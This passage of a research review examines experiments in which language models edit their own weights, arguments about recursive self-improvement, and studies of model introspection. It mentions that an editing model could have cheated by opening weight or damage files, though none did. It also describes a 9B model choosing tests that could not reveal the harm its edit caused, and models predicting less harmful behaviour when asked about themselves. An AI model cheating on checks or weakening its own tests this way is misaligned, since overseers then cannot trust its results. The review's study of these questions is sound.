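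The model has to find u itself. In a session from an earlier version of the experiment, 80.5% of its answers to the practice problems hit the token limit, but 96% of those that finished were correct. It first tried to remove the direction that separated finished from unfinished answers in late layers, where the two differed most, but this mostly did harm in its tests. It then averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers at layer 8 and removed 5% of the difference between the two averages from that layer's two output matrices. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038).

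### Eight sessions on the same model

The main experiment adds a safeguard. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 reserved problems and reports the result, and the model then submits or withdraws the edit. In three of the eight sessions, the model kept no edit because its own tests had rejected them all. In two others, it withdrew an edit after the reserved problems showed almost no gain (0.2 points). The remaining three sessions produced these edits:

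| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtracted 5 times a direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the same timing bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The second and third gains on new problems are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 each). Fan and colleagues chose the test in advance, with eight answers per problem. The 95% interval for the largest gain is 5.0 to 8.1 points.

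The edit in session 2 uses the formula above with α = 5, which reverses and amplifies the component along u instead of weakening it. In the 2 × 2 example, this value would turn the component of 10 into 10 − 50 = −40, four times as strong in the opposite direction. The best edit, from session 8, doesn't use the formula. It raises the timing bias in three quarters of the model's layers, which use a version of DeltaNet whose fast weights fade over time. The model's explanation is that this makes the weights fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The adjustment is the same in every such layer, and a programmer could have found it by trying a few values. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with a simple search of this kind, so it is unclear how much the model's reasoning about its hidden states contributed.

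As with the smaller Qwen model, the gain comes from finishing more answers. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so the last column divides the share of correct answers by the share of finished answers.

| Weights | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| After session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| After session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

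The edit hardly changes accuracy on finished answers, but it is still useful because the edited model solves more problems within the same limit of 16,384 tokens. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were apparently just long. A higher limit might have let the original model finish many of them without any edit. Fan and colleagues don't report results at a higher limit, or tests of whether the edit harmed abilities other than mathematics.

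### Whether the gains built on each other

Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises", from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. This is true for the order in which the sessions ran, but the sessions differed only in their random seeds. Each started from the original weights, so the edit in session 8 replaced the edit from session 2 without building on it.

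Three different results in random order have a one-in-six chance of rising each time. If the same sessions had run in reverse, the model in use would have reached 63.8% first and then dropped to 61.3% and 57.8%. The safeguard wouldn't have prevented this, because it compares a new edit with the original model rather than with the best edit so far. It also measured the same 2.5-point gain for the edits from sessions 1 and 8, although one was far better than the other on new problems. The eight sessions support the claims that the model sometimes finds a good edit when it starts afresh and that it usually withdraws when it has nothing worth keeping.

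### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session on a healthy model is hard to interpret, because a better set of weights may not be within reach. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested the model on a fault they had created. They replaced eight neighbouring rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread. The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems, while the original solved 58.5%. They told the model only that some values were corrupted, and gave it tools to read the damaged weights but no clean copy for comparison.

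The model first looked for the fault in the early layers and made several edits that failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight, ignoring signs. This ratio was 1,397 for the layer-30 matrix and no more than about 162 for any other. The model capped every weight in the layer-30 matrix at 15 times the median and applied the same cap to 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems. It would have solved 55.0% with only the layer-30 change, so the other 19 changes lowered its score.

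The model had tested the repair only on text, but it also worked for images. This would be expected, because the same broken matrix had disrupted every task. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original model.

The repair didn't recover the lost values. The new rows were still about ten times as large as the originals and unrelated to them, with a similarity of 0.002 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They worked because the model tolerates a lot of noise in these rows, and the cap brought the noise back into the harmless range. When choosing how much damage to do, Fan and colleagues found that random numbers 20 times the usual size did not lower accuracy on 24 easy problems, and that 60 times the usual size lowered it only from 69.8% to 66.7%.

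This also makes the fault unusually easy to find. Noise strong enough to disable the copy was far outside the normal range, so a routine check for outliers would have found it. If the ratio scales in proportion to the noise, noise of 20 times the usual size would have given a ratio of about 140, which would not stand out among the other matrices, but that noise would not have broken the model either. A fault that spreads small errors over many weights would be a harder test.

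The undamaged model did all the reasoning in the repair, while the damaged copy only supplied weights and test answers. A copy that can't solve a single problem almost certainly couldn't have written the code to repair itself. Fan and colleagues compare the repair to an injured animal that recovers and to a physician who treats themself, but a patient examined by a healthy twin would be a closer comparison. The experiment shows that a working model can diagnose a broken copy, which could be useful for hardware faults.

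In the repair sessions, the software didn't block access to other files on the computer, so the model could have cheated by opening a weight file or a record of the damage. The researchers checked all 573 code runs from the first version of the experiment and found none that did. They sealed off the working folder for the eight later sessions.

### What happened with smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-parameter (2B) model never made an edit. About 90% of its code runs failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model without weights to edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights, and the edited version solved nothing in all 17 paired tests. It kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal a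 loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude from these sessions that self-rewriting "emerges with scale". The evidence comes from only one family of models, and each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. The 27B model also had advantages that none of the smaller models had. Under the same token limit as the others, it withdrew its edit and gained nothing. Its improvements came from later sessions, in which shorter answers allowed more tests, and the best two came from a version that also let it compare four edits at once.

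The repair task is a fairer comparison because all four sizes had the same limits and a known fault to fix. Only the 27B model fixed it. The 9B model's code printed a statistic in which the damaged matrix differed from the others by a factor of about eight, but the model didn't mention it. Each model had only one session, so the results can't show how often a 9B model would succeed or a 27B model would fail.

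Some of the smaller models' difficulties may also have little to do with understanding weights. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is even smaller than the 2B model, proposes edits to itself. The software computes the relevant information in advance and restricts the model's output to valid edits of one or two places at a time. This removes the coding errors that stopped the 2B model, but it also moves much of the work outside the network. In Takehi and colleagues' experiment, Astra found a helpful edit for a model of this size. Small models can therefore have faults worth repairing, but they seem to lack the ability to find the repair.

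### From self-rewriting to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that a system improves itself, and the improved system then does this better than the original could. Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting a necessary step towards it. The argument from their results to such a process needs at least five premises:

1. A model can find edits to its weights that improve it.
2. Such edits can add new abilities as well as remove faults.
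3. The model can tell which edits are improvements.
4. An edited model is better at editing than the model it came from.
5. The gains do not shrink so quickly that the process soon levels off.

The first premise has good support for one model and one kind of weakness. The 6.6-point gain is well measured on problems the model had not seen, and it was achieved without help from a stronger model.

The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Qwen3.5-0.8B and the 27B model both improved because they finished more answers, and Gemma, which didn't have this fault, barely improved. Removing faults can also raise scores only so far. If the 27B model finished every answer and got 86% of them right, it would score 86%, and the true limit is probably lower because the problems that take longest tend to be harder. Ok and Lee's tables do show that a model can write new facts into weights, but the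 writing model already knew those facts, so this only moves knowledge from one network to another. SEAL does let a model learn from a passage it hadn't seen before, but it uses gradient descent to change the weights.

The third premise has depended on outside help in every experiment so far. Fan and colleagues' software supplies practice problems with reference answers, runs the paired tests and holds back the reserved problems. Mathematics suits this arrangement because a program can check the final answer. Research judgement and honest conduct have no comparable answer key, and a model that wrote its own might select edits that merely agree with its existing mistakes. Even with answers available, the 9B model chose tests that could not reveal the harm. An edit that helps with mathematics could also damage something the tests don't measure. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate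 every new version for safety and confirm it before use.

However, a program can generate and check an endless supply of mathematics or coding problems, so reliance on outside tests limits the number of rounds less than it limits the kinds of ability that could improve.

Fan and colleagues' experiments don't directly test the fourth premise, since the original model did all the editing. There are some reasons to expect an edited model to edit better. Larger models edited better than smaller ones, and a model that finishes more of its reasoning might also get more out of an editing session. But the difference between the 9B and 27B models is far greater than the difference the best edit made. That edit could even make the model a worse editor, because it apparently makes most of the layers forget sooner, and the model has to keep track of up to 90,000 tokens of conversation in an editing session.

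In principle, the premise is easy to test by running the original and edited models on the same target and comparing their edits. Each model would need many sessions, because the original withdrew in five out of eight. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the edited model makes the next edit, which suits this question, but a comparison with the unedited model is still needed to show whether the editing itself has improved.

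A simpler possibility is that edits accumulate without the editor improving. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 change different parts of the network, so a program could apply both. Their gains may not add up to 10.6 points, because both edits help with answers that would otherwise run out of tokens, and they could be fixing many of the same ones. Fan and colleagues don't report this combination.

Even if the first four premises are true, the fifth can fail. If the first round gains 6.6 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 13.2 points. Ok and Lee measured something similar when they let Claude Opus 5.5 keep refining its table of facts. Accuracy rose from 50.8% in the first generation to 54.4% in the fifth, while the total cost rose from $29 to $144. The writer stayed the same throughout, so this result is weak evidence about a writer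 that improves.

One objection Goworek and colleagues raise to the whole idea is that running a frontier model for hours may cost more than training a small network from scratch. This applies more to Astra's 20-hour session than to self-rewriting. Training a 27-billion-parameter model takes vastly more processor time than Fan and colleagues' best sessions, which took a few hours on a single graphics processor. If such sessions could add to a model's abilities and build on each other, cost would be a minor obstacle.

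## Whether access to its weights gives a network a model of itself

A network that can list all its weights may seem to know itself better than any person does. Chang and Lipson give this as one reason to build a quine, writing that self-replication "involves a degree of introspection and self-awareness". Chen and colleagues similarly argue that language models have an advantage over human students, because everything a model learns leaves a trace in weights that are open to inspection. The argument behind such remarks runs as follows:

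1. A network's architecture and weights fix its behaviour.
2. A network that can output or read its weights therefore has a complete description of what fixes its behaviour.
3. So it has a model of itself.

The first statement is true, apart from any randomness in how a program picks the output. The second is often an exaggeration, since Chang and Lipson's quine lists only 1% of its numbers, but a complete listing is possible in principle. The argument is weakest where it moves from a description to a model. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022), a paper on robots, defines self-modelling as learning to create a predictive model of one's own dynamics. By that definition, a list of weights is not a model until something derives predictions from it.

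### Three tasks for an exact quine

Three tasks distinguish a network that has a model of itself from one that has only a description of itself. The network has to reproduce its weights, predict its output for a new input, and predict what would change if one of its weights changed.

The two-weight network with weights 0.25 and 0.5 is an exact quine, since the query 2 returns 0.25 and the query 4 returns 0.5. Its output for the input 10 is 1.25, but it has no way to receive the question of whether that output will be above 1. Feeding in 10 produces the behaviour itself rather than a prediction of it, and any network would pass such a test.

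If the first weight rose to 0.35, the output for 10 would be 0.35 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.75. The network cannot report this either, and actually making the change would also cause it to list its weights incorrectly. The query 2 would correctly return 0.35, but the query 4 would return 0.7, although the second weight would still be 0.5.

A larger quine has the same problem. Chang and Lipson's basic network takes only a weight's coordinate as input and keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it never holds the whole description at once. Nobody would say that a printout of the weights has a model of the network, though it would do equally well on the first task.

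### Running the description

A defender of the argument can reply that the quine fails only because it does nothing with its description of itself. A system that could also run or analyse the description would pass the other two tasks. By Kleene's theorem, an ordinary program can use its own description to simulate itself on a new input. The 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights could do both tasks in practice, by running code that changed some weights and compared its answers before and after the change.

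Predicting one token of a model's output from its 27 billion weights takes about 54 billion arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. A program can do this in a fraction of a second. A model that wrote out the same arithmetic, at one token per multiplication, would need 27 billion tokens to predict one token of its own output, and each of those tokens would take another full run of the model.

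Running the network once more with a changed weight shows the effect of that change. For many weights, gradients take less computation, because one backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. In the two-weight network, the output for an input of 10 rises by w₂ × 10 = 5 for each unit increase in w₁, so raising w₁ by 0.1 adds 0.5. In most larger networks, these rates are accurate only for small changes.

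A system can't correctly answer some questions about itself, however much computation it has. For example, if it must reply yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", either reply is false.

The reply preserves the conclusion but loses what made it interesting, because the predictions come from running the weights. The system could make such predictions about any network whose weights it had, and anyone else with its weights could make the same predictions about it. Reading its weights therefore doesn't give the network privileged access, the philosophical term for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can report without observing their own behaviour.

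### Networks that predict their own activations

A network may not need access to its weights to model itself. A robot can learn to predict its own movements without a list of its parts, and a network might learn to predict its own states in the same way.

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained classifiers to predict their own hidden states. Each network has extra outputs, one for each of n activations in chosen layers, and the training loss is

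L = w_c × L_c + (w_s / n) × ‖â − a‖²

L_c is the classification loss, â is the list of predicted activations, a is the list of actual ones, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. Chang and Lipson froze their targets during each pass, but here the gradient reaches both the predictions and the targets. Training can therefore improve the predictions or make the activations easier to predict.

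The networks became simpler. In those that recognised handwritten digits, the weights of the final layer varied less, and the estimated number of parameters the network effectively uses fell. Each result is an average over ten training runs. Accuracy hardly changed, except that the two smallest networks failed to learn the digits when self-prediction counted most in training. Classifiers for colour photographs and film reviews also became simpler, and accuracy rose slightly for the reviews but not for the photographs.

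This is weak evidence of a rich self-model. In the digit networks, the layer to be predicted feeds directly into the output layer, so a network could predict that layer's activations perfectly by copying them. Premakumar and colleagues also don't report how accurate the predictions were, or what happens when a network has to predict something else of similar difficulty, such as another network's activations. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the simplification comes from self-prediction or would come from any similar second task.

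### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* by comparing how well two language models predict the behaviour of one of them. A typical question gives a prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Asking for a property of the continuation prevents the model from just continuing the prompt.

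Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

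In another test, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the new training included no examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had been relying on a memorised description of itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often.

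Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing its answer internally and then extracting the property. This would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story, since a single forward pass can't produce a story. If they are right, a language model can do a limited version of the second task by running on its weights, without receiving them as data.

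*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ, for example in their training data. Llama may be more likely than another model to give answers typical of Llama, whatever the question is. Consistent with this concern, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated judgements of grammar tracked their own probabilities for sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

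Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. If Llama predicts "u" because it is already inclined to write "Fuji", its inclination causes the report, and GPT-4o lacks that inclination. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation would count as privileged access, but deny that it shows introspection in a stronger sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own states and not merely use those states.

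### From single answers to general habits

A developer would find it more useful for a model to predict how often it gives in to pressure or misuses a tool than to predict the second letter of its next answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-reports with measured behaviour for 12 model versions on nine evaluations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

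| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

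A model's answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The one consistent effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was that the models predicted less harmful behaviour. As far as the data can show, frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own habits.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants but know little about themselves in particular. Their design has limits. On some evaluations, the models behave so similarly that there is almost nothing distinctive for each to know about itself. The evaluations where they differ most involve long interactions with tools, and a model might predict badly there because it sees only the opening.

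Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their self-prediction for the kind of question used in training, but it also changed their behaviour. The models therefore partly described how they had behaved before. The behaviour they were learning to predict changed during training, just as the weights a neural network quine learns to output do.

The results of these two studies are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a property of one answer is present in the forward pass that produces it, so training can connect a report to that property. How often a model gives in to pressure across many situations depends on its weights and can't be found in any single forward pass. The ability to read weights well would be most useful for facts of this second kind, although none of these experiments gave the models their weights.

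Running the model is not an easy substitute. Blandfort and Pawar also measured each model's behaviour on newly invented scenarios of the same type, and the resulting rates correlated at only 0.14 with those on the real evaluations. A system that can run its own description still has to choose inputs that resemble the ones it will meet.

### Reporting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report a change that an experimenter makes directly to their activations. For a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the model's activations in a later conversation, which pushed them towards the concept without putting the word in the text. In that conversation,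 Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection and named the right concept. The claim had to come before the concept's name, because a model could otherwise infer the concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make "yes" more common, so they don't simply push the model to agree. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the answer denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

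In a separate experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer to the same text therefore depended on its earlier activations, which someone reading only the text could not have seen.

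Lindsey says a model's report on its internal state shows introspective awareness only if it is accurate, depends causally on that state, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state itself. For example, the model must represent the fact that it has a thought about dust, and not just be more likely to output the word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this last condition.

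Other researchers have found similar effects in models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B's written answers usually denied an injection, but the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed a trace of it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a little extra training raised detection to 95.5%, with 71.2% of new concepts named correctly and no false alarms. The training may have created this ability rather than revealed it.

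### Whether detection is introspection

Singh and colleagues agree that concept injection tests privileged access, because the text doesn't contain the information, but object that a model could pass just by detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, made the model obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. That answer is defensible, since an obsession planted by the prompt could fairly count as an injected thought, but the models also failed to separate the two cases when "the text was manipulated" was a third option. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

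They also re-examined an experiment in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. A simple classifier that received only the input embeddings did as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the most common label. The model apparently didn't need access to its own activations to succeed in the original experiment.

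Accurate reports don't settle the matter, as an even simpler case shows. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would detect many injections without representing anything about its thoughts. Singh and colleagues compare the stronger ability they have in mind to reflection in programming, where a program can get descriptions of the values it uses and act on them.

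In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how obvious a trace an injection leaves. They altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a linear classifier to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt.

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Classifier | The model's own answer |
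|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even with random, untrained weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The location of the injection is therefore easy to recover, and a network can answer correctly without a general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin and colleagues add that this doesn't rule out introspection. A person can have genuine access to a toothache even if a dentist can see the cavity.

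The case for introspection depends on what happens between the trace and the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an injection, and others that influence which position it reports. It concludes that the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that components that detect anomalies also help trained models to report ordinary internal signals, so the ability may not be limited to artificial disturbances. Singh and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, although a chain of simple detectors could also have separable parts.

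### Training models to explain their computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with an outside observer more direct by training several models to explain the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. The explanations were of directions in the target's hidden state that respond to a recognisable kind of input. For example, the right description of a direction that is active on Tokyo, New York and Paris would be "city names". An explainer model receives the direction in place of a token and learns to write the description.

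| Explainer | Descriptions of new directions | Descriptions of whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training example | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The columns use different scores out of 100, so scores can only be compared within a column. The target explained itself much better than Qwen or the 70B Llama did, most clearly for whole hidden states, which were not part of the training. But its close relative Llama 3 8B did equally well. The format of the hidden states also affects the scores. The 70B model needs a converter because its hidden states have a different size, and fitting that converter to the target's activations in advance raised its score on new directions from 63.9 to 74.1.

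Li and colleagues also tested a counterpart to the third task. They trained explainers to predict how the target's output changes when an experimenter replaces one of its activations, and they report an advantage for self-explanation there as well. The experimenter changes an activation rather than a weight, but the model still has to answer a "what if" question about its own workings. Strictly, the explainer is no longer the target, because training changes the explainer's weights while the target stays fixed. This avoids Blandfort and Pawar's moving target, but it means the model explains itself as it was before training.

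Whether any of this amounts to access that an outsider lacks depends on the outsider. Someone who sees only the text cannot detect an injected concept, but Rubin and colleagues' classifier, which sees the activations, detected injected concepts better than the model did. Anyone with the weights can recompute a network's states, so they are never private in the way that hunger is. Singh and colleagues cite a standard that allows for this, under which a model introspects only if it is more reliable about itself than any outside process that uses the same amount of computation or less. Self-explanation might meet this standard in some cases, because the model already has the right format for its own activations, but Llama 3 8B has nearly the same format and takes the same amount of computation to run.
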